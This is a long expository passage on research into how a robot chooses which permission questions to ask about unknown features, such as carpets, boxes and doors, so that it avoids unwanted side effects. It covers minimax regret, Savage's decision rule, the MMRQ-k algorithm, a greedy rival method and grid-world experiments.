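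Evidence from the uncertain-reward problem suggests that an incomplete set can still be good enough. Regan and Boutilier found that a small part of the nondominated set gave very close approximations to the minimax regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) later observed that the full set is generally too large to save any work. The user can interrupt their method at any time and have a proven bound on the error so far. The five-second cutoff has no such bound, so the robot cannot tell how much a longer search would have improved its question.

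### Why a crude search cannot make the robot unsafe

The robot never carries out the search's hypothetical plans, so a mistake in the search can affect what it asks but cannot add to what it is allowed to do. If a very bad search leads the robot to ask about b3 and d3, and the person says yes to both, the robot still takes the long way around in fifteen steps, as it would have without asking. Any other question would also leave it at least as well off, because an answer either adds a permission or confirms a restriction the robot was already observing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, if the agent already has a safe policy, "quick and dirty" versions of their methods can never harm it. This comparison leaves out the time the person spends answering a useless question.

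If the robot knows of no safe policy, it asks more questions when its search is crude. In the worst case it asks about every unknown feature, and it then finds a safe policy if there is one. It must not treat an incomplete search as evidence that no safe policy exists. A robot that had found only the carpet route, for example, would be wrong to give up when the person said no to the carpet. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues had the agent in the 10 × 10 grid solve the linear program to check whether a safe policy existed, instead of using its partial lists to decide when to stop asking.

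Grouping features is safe only if they are guaranteed to be correlated, as the 2018 paper requires, because the robot uses the group to interpret the answer as well as to choose the question. A robot that moves b2 because the person said yes to b1 is acting on permission it inferred but never received. If the guarantee is wrong and b2 is the one box with glasses in it, the robot may break them. If the designer only suspects that the boxes are alike, the robot can still group them when choosing a question, provided it then moves only the box it asked about.

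## Choosing a question by its worst-case regret

With k = 2, the search for dominating policies leaves the robot six pairs of features to choose from, all drawn from the carpet c, the boxes b1 and b2, and the door d2. The robot asks its question, or *query*, before it starts moving and cannot ask a follow-up.

The best pair depends on answers the robot has not yet heard. If the person does not mind about the carpet, any pair that includes c saves eleven steps. If the person does mind, but would let the robot move b1 and open d2, the pair {b1, d2} saves nine steps, and a robot that asked about the carpet has wasted one of the two features in its question. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each query by its worst-case regret.

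### From an answer to a regret

Let q be a query, and let F be the set of unknown features that the person regards as free. The agent chooses q but does not know F. Once the person has answered, the agent may change only those unknown features that are in both q and F. The value of its best policy at that point is the *post-answer utility*:

u(q, F) = max { V(π) : π ∈ Π(U \ (q ∩ F)) }

U is the set of unknown features, and Π(L) is the set of policies that leave L and every locked feature alone. Suppose the robot asks about {c, d2}, and the person would allow it to change b1 and d2 but not the carpet. The person therefore permits only d2, so the robot walks around the boxes and through the door, and u = −9. The person would also have accepted the six-step route that pushes b1 aside, but the robot may not move b1 because it did not ask about it.

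Had the robot asked {b1, d2}, it would have taken the six-step route. The difference, 3, is its regret for asking {c, d2} instead of {b1, d2} when F = {b1, d2}. The comparison comes out differently for other people:

| Features the person allows | Value after asking {c, d2} | Value after asking {b1, d2} |
|---|---|---|
| none | −15 | −15 |
| c | −4 | −15 |
| b1 | −15 | −15 |
| d2 | −9 | −9 |
| c, b1 | −4 | −15 |
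| c, d2 | −4 | −9 |
| b1, d2 | −9 | −6 |
| c, b1, d2 | −4 | −6 |

The table leaves out b2, because permission to move it makes no difference to a robot that has not asked about it.

The *pairwise maximum regret* of q against a rival query q′ is the largest such difference over all possible sets F:

PMR(q, q′) = max over F ⊆ U of [ u(q′, F) − u(q, F) ]

Pairwise maximum regret depends on the order of the two queries. It is 3 for {c, d2} against {b1, d2} and 11 for {b1, d2} against {c, d2}.

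The *maximum regret* of q is its largest pairwise maximum regret against any rival of the same size, and the *minimax-regret query* is the query whose maximum regret is smallest:

MR(q) = max over q′ of PMR(q, q′)

q* = argmin over q of MR(q)

Zhang and colleagues describe this calculation as reasoning about an imaginary adversary. The agent proposes a query, and the adversary picks the alternative query and the person's wishes that would make the proposal look worst. These choices give the largest loss that the agent's information does not rule out, though the real person's wishes may well be more convenient.

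### Why a few routes are enough

A direct calculation would try every rival query with every set F. In the switch example each query has five rivals, and the six unknown features allow 64 sets, so the six queries need 6 × 5 × 64 = 1,920 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues simplify the formula so that the adversary only has to choose a policy. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose the adversary has chosen a rival q′ and a set F. Let π′ be the best policy for an agent that asked q′ and heard the answer. It changes only features that are in both q′ and F, so it changes at most k unknown features.
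2. Now let the adversary lock every unknown feature that π′ leaves alone, which shrinks F to rel(π′). An agent that asked q′ can still follow π′. It has no new permissions, so it cannot do any better than π′.
3. An agent that asked q has no new permissions either and may have lost some. Its value stays the same or falls, so the gap between the two agents is at least as large as before.
4. The adversary therefore loses nothing by considering only sets of the form rel(π′). Each π′ is the best policy when the person has locked everything outside q′ ∩ F, which makes it a dominating policy, and DomPolicies has already found it.

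The adversary can also use any dominating policy that changes at most k unknown features, because some query of size k covers all of those features. The maximum regret is therefore

MR(q) = max over π′ ∈ Γ with |rel(π′)| ≤ k of [ V(π′) − max { V(π) : π ∈ Π(U \ (q ∩ rel(π′))) } ]

The policy π′ that produces the maximum is the *adversarial policy* for q. The inner term is the value of the best policy that changes only features in both q and rel(π′). For the query {c, d2} and the route that pushes b1 aside, the only shared feature is d2. The best route that changes only d2 has value −9, so the regret is −6 − (−9) = 3.

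The limit on the size of rel(π′) excludes policies that no query of k features could have made available. With k = 2, for example, a route that needs three permissions does not count toward regret.

### The six pairs compared

With five routes and six queries, the robot now has 30 differences to work out. The long way around never produces any regret, because the robot can always take it. The other four routes give these results:

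| Query | Carpet, c (−4) | Box and door, b1 and d2 (−6) | Box and door, b2 and d2 (−7) | Door only, d2 (−9) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c, d2} | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| {c, b1} | 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| {c, b2} | 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| {b1, d2} | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| {b2, d2} | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| {b1, b2} | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. The worst case for this query is a person who would let the robot push b1 aside and open d2, but not cross the carpet. The robot then takes nine steps when six would have been enough.

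The same person is the worst case for {c, b1} and {c, b2}. The robot asks about the carpet and a box and learns that the carpet is off limits. Because it didn't ask about d2, it has no permission to open that door, so it walks fifteen steps instead of six. For the three pairs without c, the worst case is a person who would allow only the carpet. The robot again walks fifteen steps, and a query that included the carpet would have reduced that to four.

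The best query depends on how many features it can include. With k = 1, the comparison excludes the two box routes because each needs two permissions. The carpet is the best single feature to ask about, with a maximum regret of 6, compared with 11 for each of the others. With k = 3, the best query is {c, b1, d2}, with a maximum regret of 2.

The robot can do badly even when the maximum regret is small. When it may ask about only one feature and asks about the carpet, it walks nine more steps than a robot that knew all the person's wishes if the person would allow b1 and d2. The maximum regret is still only six, because no other single-feature query could have saved more than six steps compared with asking about the carpet. If the person allows nothing, the robot walks fifteen steps after any query, so the regret is zero.

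### From statistics to uncertain rewards

The idea comes from statistics. Abraham Wald had developed a theory in which a person who doesn't know the state of the world chooses the act with the best worst-case outcome. *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) introduced the version based on regret, and *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains it at length. In this version, the loss from an act is the most the person could have earned by knowing the state of the world, minus what the act earns. The person chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. In the querying problem, the acts are queries and the states of the world are the possible sets F.

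Savage avoided the word "regret" because he thought it was emotional and might suggest that the person always finds out what was lost. The robot usually doesn't find out. If it asks about {c, d2} and is told that it may open the door but not cross the carpet, it never learns what the person thinks about the boxes, so it can't tell whether it lost three steps, two or none.

Savage defends the rule by imagining a critic whose broker has told him that a different act is better. Savage can reply that the most he can lose is known and small, and that the critic cannot say the same of his own suggestion. He finds this reply convincing when other acts risk much larger losses than this limit, leaving aside states that are almost incredible. In the switch example, the robot can lose at most 3 with {c, d2}, but the other pairs risk losses of 9 or 11.

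Savage adds a second principle for choosing among acts with the same maximum loss. It rules out any act if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The robot would need this principle if it had to choose among the three pairs without the carpet. All three have a maximum regret of 11, so minimax regret ranks them equally, although {b1, b2} never helps and {b1, d2} often does.

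Savage also lets a person choose at random, which can lower the maximum loss. If the robot asked {b1, d2} with probability 3/14 and {c, d2} otherwise, its largest expected regret would fall from 3 to about 2.4. But this limit holds only on average, so a robot that drew {b1, d2} could still end up eleven steps behind. Zhang and colleagues' definition compares fixed queries, so its limit holds every time.

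Savage's rule dealt with an unknown state of the world. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes how researchers later applied it when the unknown is what a user wants. Regan and Boutilier (2012) extended this use to sequential planning in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2009. Their agent knows only a set of reward functions that might be correct. A policy's regret under one of these functions is how much less value it achieves than the best policy for that function, and the agent looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It can then ask the user whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number b. Each answer narrows the set, and the agent uses its current regret calculation to choose which reward to ask about next.

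Zhang and colleagues adapted their definition of pairwise maximum regret from Regan and Boutilier, but apply it to queries instead of policies. An agent that is unsure of its rewards can follow any policy and may choose a bad one. The robot in the building is not allowed to follow a policy that changes an unknown feature, so its permissions already determine which policy it should follow, and it only has to choose the query.

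In Regan and Boutilier's problem, the agent also has to stop the adversary from choosing a new reward function at every step, which would give the adversary too much power. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) extends the approach to uncertain costs and transition probabilities, and bounds how far such an adversary can overstate the maximum regret. In the querying problem, the adversary cannot do this because it picks a single set F, which applies to both queries for the whole run.

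### Maximin cannot tell the queries apart

Regan and Boutilier note that most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used the *maximin* criterion, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. This criterion doesn't help the robot choose a question. Whatever the robot asks, in the worst case the person allows nothing and the robot takes the long way around. Every query therefore has a worst outcome of −15, including a query about b3 and d3, and so does asking nothing.

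Ruling out the case where the person allows no changes would not help either. The query {c, d2} still yields −15 if only b1 is free, and {b1, d2} still yields −15 if only the carpet is free. Every pair has some unhelpful answer like these.

Savage found the same defect in Wald's original rule, which amounts to maximin. A man about to use a ladder realises that it may be defective. If he throws it away and buys a new one, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. His worst outcome is therefore a loss of 1 if he throws it away and a loss of 10 if he uses it, so under maximin he throws it away. He would do the same after any number of successful tests, as long as the tests could be wrong. Under maximin, even free evidence can be worthless to him. This matters for the robot because it asks its question to get evidence.

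Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe maximin's focus on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are, as a central objection to the criterion. They show that an agent can ignore "bad" states without violating the usual axioms for maximin if payoffs in those states are always lower than in all the others. The robot's problem does not meet this condition, because the robot can end up with −15 even when the person would have allowed it to change the carpet, if it doesn't ask.

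Regret needs no special exception for the hopeless case, where the person allows nothing. All queries do equally badly there, so none has any regret. A query has regret only where another query would have done better for the same person. Regan and Boutilier give this as a reason to use regret for choosing questions, since regret indicates how much the agent could gain from more information and maximin does not.

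### What a prior would change

An agent could also choose the query with the best average result. For that it needs a *prior*, a probability P(F) for each possible set of wishes F. It then computes the expected post-answer utility of each query q, the sum of P(F) · u(q, F) over all F.

The same three researchers, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, had taken this approach a year earlier in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2017), for a robot unsure of its operator's goals. The robot has a list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each, and it may ask one multiple-choice question with k options. It values a question by how good its best policy would be after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The robot loses nothing by offering only policies as options, because it can replace any other question with one that offers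 the policies it would follow after each answer.

Finding the best set of k policies is hard, so the robot adds them one at a time, each time choosing the policy that improves the set most. This guarantees at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible expected value, which is 75 per cent for k = 2. A person would struggle to compare complete policies, so the robot looks for a question about short sequences of actions whose answer would best predict which policy the person would have picked.

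In the switch example, a prior can reverse the choice. Suppose the designer believes that the person will allow the carpet with probability 0.02, and will allow b1 and d2 with probability 0.95 each, all independently. The expected values of the two leading queries are:

- {c, d2}: 0.02 × (−4) + 0.98 × [0.95 × (−9) + 0.05 × (−15)] ≈ −9.19
- {b1, d2}: 0.95 × [0.95 × (−6) + 0.05 × (−9)] + 0.05 × (−15) ≈ −6.59

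Asking about b1 instead of the carpet saves 2.6 steps on average. The robot that minimises its maximum regret still asks about the carpet, because with {b1, d2} it could lose eleven steps. That loss occurs only if the person allows the carpet and forbids the door, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. The three-step loss with {c, d2} happens about 88 per cent of the time. The robot compares only the maximum losses, 11 steps and 3 steps, and doesn't take these probabilities into account.

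Savage gives an example in which the rule looks even worse. He imagines someone in the early 1950s being offered an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. To minimise their maximum loss, they should toss a coin to decide whether to take it. Yet almost anyone at the time would have thought a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment.

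The case for regret is strongest when nobody has a trustworthy prior. Savage believed that a person's probabilities should guide decisions, but he admitted that they are often vague, and that he might then prefer a guaranteed limit on his loss to an estimate of his average loss. Regan and Boutilier cite this guarantee as an advantage over methods that use a prior. In the robot's case, the guarantee is that no other pair would have saved it more than three additional steps, whether or not the designer is right about people and their carpets.

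A prior does not have to be accurate to be useful. Both leading queries include d2, and they differ in whether the second feature is c or b1. With d2 at 0.95, asking about the carpet has the better average only if permission for it is more than about 54 per cent as likely as permission for b1. If b1's probability is 0.95, the carpet's would have to exceed 0.51, so the designer's estimate of 0.02 would have to be badly wrong. If the designer instead gives every feature an even chance, {c, d2} has the best average of the six pairs, and the two criteria agree. A designer who knows roughly how people feel about carpets should therefore use that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues use probabilities in their later work on asking about one feature at a time.

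### A new route that reverses the choice

An agent that minimises its maximum regret can reverse its preference between two queries when an option that belongs to neither is added or removed, which never happens if it uses maximin or expected value.

In another building, the robot may again ask about two features. It can reach the switch in 2 steps by crossing a rug (a), in 10 by moving a box (b), or in 12 by opening a door (d). If it changes nothing, it needs 20. The best query is {a, b}. Its worst case is a person who allows only the door, because the robot then takes 20 steps instead of 12, a regret of 8. For {a, d}, the worst case is a person who allows only the box, and the regret is 10.

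Now hang a curtain, e, beyond the door. A robot that may both open the door and move the curtain reaches the switch in 9 steps. The maximum regrets become:

| Query | Without the curtain | With the curtain |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 8 | 11 |
| {a, d} | 10 | 10 |
| {b, d} | 18 | 18 |
| {a, e} | not available | 11 |
| {b, e} | not available | 18 |
| {d, e} | not available | 18 |

The worst case for {a, b} is now a person who allows the door and the curtain, since the robot walks 20 steps when 9 would have been enough. With the same person, a robot that asked {a, d} walks only 3 extra steps, because it can still go through the door in 12. The worst case for {a, d} is still the person who allows only the box, so {a, d} becomes the best query.

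Neither {a, b} nor {a, d} includes the curtain, so a robot that asks either query may not touch it. Each query therefore leads to the same route as before, whatever the person's wishes are. The new route affects only what the robot could have done by asking something else.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection against Savage's rule. Savage illustrates it with a customer who is about to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck instead. Such a switch can be reasonable if the new option provides information. A diner who sees a difficult dish on a menu may infer that the cook is skilled and change their order, even if they don't want the difficult dish. But the curtain provides no such clue to the robot, because the method assumes that the person's view of one feature reveals nothing about any other.

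Savage concedes that it would be absurd to claim the rule finds the best act, but he defends it as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say which act is best. Anyone who avoids the reversal by ranking all acts consistently, and who also accepts what Savage calls the sure-thing principle, is in effect assigning probabilities to the possible states. The principle is, roughly, that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same result. Maximin ranks acts consistently but violates the principle. In the switch example, it ranks {c, d2} and {b1, b2} equally, although {c, d2} is never worse and is often much better.

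He also suggests a way of looking at the reversal that makes it less strange. A banquet committee about to choose chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available, because the new option changes what its members would be giving up. The robot could treat the possible sets of wishes as members of a committee and choose the query that gives no member much to complain about. The analogy is imperfect because the robot works for one person with one set of wishes, and does not have to be fair to the other sets.

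A defender can also point out that adding the curtain raises the most a robot can miss by asking {a, b}, from an 8-step saving to an 11-step saving that another question would have secured. Regret measures such missed savings, so it has to depend on which questions are possible. But the reversal can still do harm. If the person allows only the box, the robot that switched to {a, d} walks 20 steps instead of 10, and it switched because of a curtain it was never going to move.

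By Savage's test, the rule suits this building poorly. The smallest maximum regret is 10 steps and the longest walk is 20, so the guarantee is weak with or without the curtain. The rule suits the switch example better, where the best query, {c, d2}, has a maximum regret of 3 and the next best has 9. A new route would have to add at least 6 to the maximum regret of {c, d2} before another of the original pairs could match it.

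## Computing the best question, and how it performed in tests

In the switch example, the robot found the best pair by computing the maximum regret of all six. This takes much more computation as the number of features grows. Ten relevant features allow 210 different four-feature queries, and thirty allow 27,405. Zhang and colleagues wrote an algorithm, MMRQ-k (minimax-regret query of k features), that finds the best query and can skip evaluating many of the others.

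Evaluating a single query takes fairly little computation. The robot already has the list Γ of dominating policies, so it can look up the adversary's options there. It can also look up its own best reply, because the best policy under any set of permissions is a dominating policy. It solves no more linear programs at this stage and only needs to reduce the number of queries it evaluates.

### Skipping a query without evaluating it

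Suppose the robot has evaluated the query {c, d2} and found that its maximum regret is 3. The adversarial policy pushes b1 aside and opens d2, which takes six steps, but the query covers only d2, so the robot takes nine. The query {b2, d2} also covers only d2 among the features this policy changes, so its maximum regret is at least 3. The carpet route raises it to 11, but the robot can rule out {b2, d2} as an improvement on {c, d2} without computing the exact value.

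Zhang and colleagues call this relation *query dominance*. Let adv(q) be the adversarial policy for a query q, so that rel(adv(q)) is the set of unknown features that this policy changes. Their Theorem 3 states:

if q′ ∩ rel(adv(q)) ⊆ q ∩ rel(adv(q)), then MR(q′) ≥ MR(q)

The condition means that q′ covers no feature of the adversarial policy that q leaves uncovered. The proof has three steps:

1. MR(q′) is the largest regret that any of the adversary's policies can cause, and adv(q) is one of those policies. MR(q′) is therefore at least V(adv(q)) minus the value the robot can achieve against adv(q) after asking q′.
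2. Against adv(q), the robot that asked q′ may change only the features in q′ ∩ rel(adv(q)). By the condition, the robot that asked q may change all of these and perhaps more, so it does at least as well.
3. Replacing the first robot's value with the second's can therefore only shrink the difference. The result is V(adv(q)) minus the value after asking q, which is MR(q).

The test is one comparison of small sets, and the robot only has to store rel(adv(q)) for each query it has evaluated. In the switch example, {c, d2} dominates {c, b2} and {b2, d2}. It does not dominate the three queries that include b1, because b1 is the feature in rel(adv({c, d2})) that {c, d2} leaves out.

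A dominated query can still be the better one for a particular person, because dominance compares only the worst cases. If someone would let the robot move b2 and open d2 but not cross the carpet, asking about {b2, d2} leads to a seven-step route instead of a nine-step one.

### Leaving some features out altogether

Dominance removes queries one at a time, and the robot would still have to generate each query to test it. A second result lets the robot ignore some of the relevant features, along with every query that contains them.

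A set W of at least k relevant features is a *sufficient feature set* if, for every k-feature query formed from W, the adversarial policy changes only features in W. By Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper, the best query from a sufficient feature set is as good as the best query from all the relevant features.

Zhang and colleagues only sketch a proof of this, but a short proof follows from query dominance. Let q′ be any query that contains at least one feature outside W.

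1. Build a new query q from W. Keep every feature of q′ that is in W, and replace the others with any unused features from W until q has k features. There are enough of these because W has at least k features.
2. Since W is sufficient, adv(q) changes only features in W. The features of q′ that lie outside W therefore cover no part of it.
3. Any part of adv(q) that q′ does cover belongs to W, so q kept it. The condition for dominance holds, and MR(q′) ≥ MR(q).

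Every query that includes a feature outside W thus has a replacement inside W that is at least as good. In the switch example, W = {c, b1, d2} is sufficient, as the trace below confirms. For the query {b1, b2}, the robot can replace b2 with the carpet to get {c, b1}. The adversarial policy for {c, b1} pushes b1 aside and opens d2, so including b2 in the query would not counter it. The replacement lowers the maximum regret from 11 to 9.

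### The algorithm step by step

The robot does not know in advance which features make a sufficient set. MMRQ-k builds one as it goes:

1. Start with any query of k relevant features. Put it on a list of queries to examine, and let W consist of its features.
2. Take a query from the list. If some query that the algorithm has already evaluated dominates it, discard it.
3. Otherwise, compute its maximum regret and its adversarial policy, and add the features that this policy changes to W.
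4. Put on the list every k-feature query from W that the algorithm has not yet discarded or evaluated.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty. Return the evaluated query with the smallest maximum regret.

W can only grow and never includes more than the relevant features, so the algorithm always stops. Starting from {c, d2}, it runs as follows on the switch example:

| Query | Maximum regret | Features the adversarial policy changes | W afterwards |
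|---|---|---|---|
| {c, d2} | 3 | b1, d2 | c, d2, b1 |
| {c, b1} | 9 | b1, d2 | c, d2, b1 |
| {b1, d2} | 11 | c | c, d2, b1 |

The first evaluation adds b1 to W, which puts two new queries on the list. The query {c, d2} dominates neither of them, so the algorithm evaluates both. Their adversarial policies change no features outside W, so the list is now empty. The algorithm returns {c, d2} after evaluating three of the six queries, without ever examining b2.

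Even with a bad starting query, the algorithm still evaluates only three queries in this example. If it begins with {b1, b2}, the adversary crosses the carpet, so the algorithm adds c to W, and {b1, b2} then dominates every query without the carpet. If {c, b1} comes next, its adversarial policy adds d2 to W, which now has all four relevant features. Of the four queries left, the algorithm discards {b1, d2}, {b2, d2} and {c, b2} by dominance and evaluates only {c, d2}.

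Theorem 2 requires the adversarial policy of every query from W to change only features in W, but MMRQ-k never computes adversarial policies for the queries it discards. A similar argument closes this small gap. Suppose MMRQ-k discarded q, the replacement for some outside query q′, and an evaluated query e dominated q. The adversarial policy for e, adv(e), changes only features in W, since step 3 added them to W. Within W, q covers everything that q′ covers, and e covers every part of adv(e) that q covers. So e also dominates q′, and discarding q loses nothing.

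### How much it saves

How many queries the algorithm can skip depends on the layout. In the fork, where each route crosses one carpet, the best two-feature query is about the carpets on the two best routes, {c1, c2}. Zhang and colleagues use this case to show the algorithm working well. The adversary replies to {c1, c2} with the third route, and to any other query with the best route that query misses, which crosses c1 or c2. Once W contains c1, c2 and c3, the algorithm can ignore the other carpets. With ten carpets and {c1, c2} as the starting query, it evaluates three of the 45 possible two-feature queries.

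In the chain example, where the best route crosses all n carpets, the algorithm stops after evaluating the first pair. The paper's formula for maximum regret excludes policies that change more than k features, here two, and the chain has more than two carpets. The adversary therefore can't use the best route, and every pair has a regret of zero. The paper gives the chain as a case in which the algorithm would evaluate every pair, which would be right if the adversary could use that route.

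The corridor with ten separate carpets better illustrates the limit of the savings. Suppose the detours around the carpets differ in length. The adversary responds to any query by crossing the k carpets with the longest detours among those the query left out. These carpets are always among the 2k with the longest detours, so W never grows beyond those 2k if the algorithm starts with the top k.

| k | Possible queries | Queries that MMRQ-k evaluates |
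|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 |
| 3 | 120 | 20 |
| 4 | 210 | 70 |
| 5 | 252 | 252 |

Dominance discards nothing in this layout, so the whole saving comes from leaving out features, and it disappears when 2k reaches the number of carpets. The corridor was also the worst case for finding the dominating policies, which took 1,024 linear programs. MMRQ-k needs those policies before it starts, so for a small k, finding them takes far more computation here than finding a question.

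### A greedy rival

A method that needs less computation builds the query greedily, without revisiting earlier choices. Zhang and colleagues adapted one from research on recommender systems, where a program shows a customer several products and learns from the one the customer picks. Viappiani and Boutilier first published the original, which they call the setwise chain of adversaries, in 2009, and describe it in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020). The program starts with the product whose maximum regret is smallest. It then finds the product an adversary would name to make the current selection look worst, adds that product, and repeats until it has k products.

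They also give a small example in which the chain goes wrong. Each of five products has a score on two attributes, and the program does not know how much weight the customer gives to each. The safest single recommendation is a compromise that scores 0.5 and 0.3. No customer would like it best, but none would lose more than 0.5 by taking it instead of their favorite. The chain begins with this compromise and adds a product that scores 1 and 0. A customer who cares only about the second attribute would then lose 0.45. The best pair leaves out the compromise, and no customer offered that pair would lose more than 0.07.

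Zhang and colleagues call the version for side effects *Chain of Adversaries*. The agent starts with an empty query instead of a compromise. In each round it finds the adversarial policy for the current query, ignoring any policy that would give the query more than k features, and adds that policy's features. It stops when the query has k features or a round adds nothing. Every round but the last adds at least one feature, so there are at most k + 1 rounds. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues describe the method as linear in k.

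On the switch example with k = 2, the greedy method finds the right query, {c, d2}. Against an empty query, the adversary's best choice is the carpet route, which saves eleven steps, so the method adds c. Each box route would now bring the total to three features, so the adversary can use only the route through d2, which saves six steps, and the method adds d2. The MMRQ-k trace above started from {c, d2} because it is the greedy result, and Zhang and colleagues' implementation also starts from the greedy result.

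The slides contain a case where the greedy method fails. A robot has three carpets to ask about and may ask about two. Its routes can be set out like this:

| Carpets crossed | Cost |
|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | 0 |
| c1 | 1 |
| c3 | 10 |
| none | 20 |

The adversary's best choice against an empty query is the zero-cost route over c1 and c2, which saves 20. These two features fill the query, so the greedy method asks about {c1, c2}. If the person then allows only c3, the robot takes a route of cost 20 when it could have taken one of cost 10, so the maximum regret is 10. The best query is {c1, c3}, which has a maximum regret of only 1, reached when the person would allow c1 and c2.

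The greedy method picks the route with the largest saving, regardless of how many features that route uses up. It gives c2 the last place in the query, even though permission for c2 saves the robot only one unit once it may cross c1. A method that added one feature at a time would have chosen c1 and then c3. But it would have trouble with pairs like b1 and d2, since permission to change the box saves nothing without permission to change the door.

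MMRQ-k corrects the mistake if it starts from {c1, c2}. The adversarial policy crosses c3, so W grows to include all three carpets. The algorithm then evaluates {c1, c3}, which has a maximum regret of 1, and {c2, c3}, which has a maximum regret of 20, and returns {c1, c3}. Because the starting query remains a candidate, the algorithm never returns a worse query than the greedy one, even if the designer stops it early.

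Viappiani and Boutilier also used their chain as the starting point for a second method, *query iteration*. It repeatedly replaces each product in the selection with the one that would best suit the customers who would have picked it, until no further replacement reduces the maximum regret. This is not guaranteed to find the best selection. In their example with three products to show, it can end at the best set, a worse set, or only two products, depending on where it starts.

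### The grid experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulated 6 × 6 grid. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and must turn off a switch in the top right corner. At each step it moves north, east or northeast. Ten cells have carpets, all clean at the start, and each carpet is one unknown feature. A cell with a carpet has a reward of 0, and every other cell has a random reward between −1 and 0. The robot therefore generally prefers to walk on carpets, which makes permission to do so valuable. Transitions are deterministic, and γ = 1.

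MMRQ-k is meant to improve on a safe policy that the agent already has, so the left column and top row were kept free of carpets. The robot could always reach the switch along that edge. The carpets were placed at random in the other 25 cells, and only their positions differed across the 1,500 trials.

They compared six ways of choosing the k features to ask about:

- brute force, which finds the relevant features and then evaluates every query of size k
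- MMRQ-k
- Chain of Adversaries
- k relevant features chosen at random
- k unknown features chosen at random, whether relevant or not
- no question at all

To compare trials with different layouts, they rescaled the maximum regret of each query:

normalized MR(q) = (MR(q) − MR(q*)) / (MR(q₀) − MR(q*))

Here q* is the minimax-regret query and q₀ is a useless query, made up of features that are irrelevant or that the agent already knows about. The best query scores 0 and a useless one scores 1.

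In the switch example, the best pair has a maximum regret of 3 and a useless pair such as {b3, d3} has 11, so {c, b1}, with 9, scores (9 − 3) / (11 − 3) = 0.75. The pair {b1, d2} scores 1, the same as {b3, d3}, although asking about it would help anyone who would let the robot open the door. The scale also doesn't show how many steps are at stake, because it gives the same range to a grid where permissions save many steps and one where they save almost none.

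### What the comparison found

MMRQ-k found a minimax-regret query in every case, matching brute force. The theorems already guarantee this, so the match mainly checks that the program is correct. The speedup over brute force is an empirical finding, because the theorems do not settle how often the algorithm can skip a query in a typical grid. Brute force slowed so quickly that the plot of computing times shows it only for k = 1, 2 and 3. In their three-page summary, Zhang and colleagues say that brute force soon becomes computationally intractable as k grows. The greedy method was even faster than MMRQ-k.

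When k was small, the greedy method could often find the best features. As k grew, it fell behind MMRQ-k because it had more chances to choose a bad feature. When k came close to ten, the number of unknown features, every method that asked a question did well because the query included nearly all of them. Overall, the two random methods and asking nothing did considerably worse than either MMRQ-k or the greedy method.

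Zhang and colleagues also grouped the trials by the number of relevant features, for k = 2 and k = 4. If fewer than k features are relevant, a query that contains all of them is optimal, and every method except the two that ignore relevance finds one. If slightly more than k are relevant, a random choice among them may be the best query, and the greedy choice comes close to it. The gap between MMRQ-k and the other methods was widest with k = 4 and all ten carpets relevant, which gave 210 possible queries. Few trials had only a handful of relevant features, so those results have wider error bars.

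Based on these results, the greedy method seems reasonable for an agent that may ask about one or two features, because it is faster than MMRQ-k and often finds the same query. MMRQ-k is most useful when the agent can ask about several features but far fewer than all of them.

The experiment used only one kind of world, so it is harder to say how wide the gaps are elsewhere. All ten unknown features are carpets that each cover one cell. The robot can usually reach a carpet without crossing another one, so the grid has few pairs like the box and the door. A building full of such pairs could change the ranking of the methods that need less computation. Ten unknown features are also too few to show how computing time grows in a house with hundreds of objects. The advantage over brute force should hold in other layouts, though its size may differ, because MMRQ-k never evaluates a query that brute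 force skips.

The choice of measure also favors MMRQ-k. The researchers score the methods by maximum regret, which MMRQ-k minimises, so other methods, such as greedy or random queries, can at best tie with it.

### Answers that follow the odds

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which MMRQ-k could have done worse than the other methods. Instead of assuming the worst case, they simulated a person who would call any unknown feature free to change with probability p, and compared the methods by expected regret. When p was very low, the choice of method hardly mattered because asking rarely helped. When p was close to 1, the greedy method did about as well as MMRQ-k. In between, MMRQ-k did better. They describe this result only in words.

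The three-carpet example from the slides follows the same pattern and shows why. Suppose that the person allows each carpet independently with probability p. After asking {c1, c2}, the robot pays 0 if it may cross both, 1 if it may cross only c1, and 20 otherwise. After asking {c1, c3}, it pays 1 if it may cross c1, 10 if it may cross only c3, and 20 if it may cross neither. The expected costs are:

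| p | Greedy query {c1, c2} | Minimax-regret query {c1, c3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.05 | 18.58 |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 8.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

Asking {c1, c3} instead of the greedy query {c1, c2} saves p × (10 − 11p) on average. The saving is close to zero when p is small and negative when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The greedy query relies on the person saying yes to both c1 and c2, which a very permissive person is likely to do. With anyone less permissive, the robot gains more from having c3 to fall back on.

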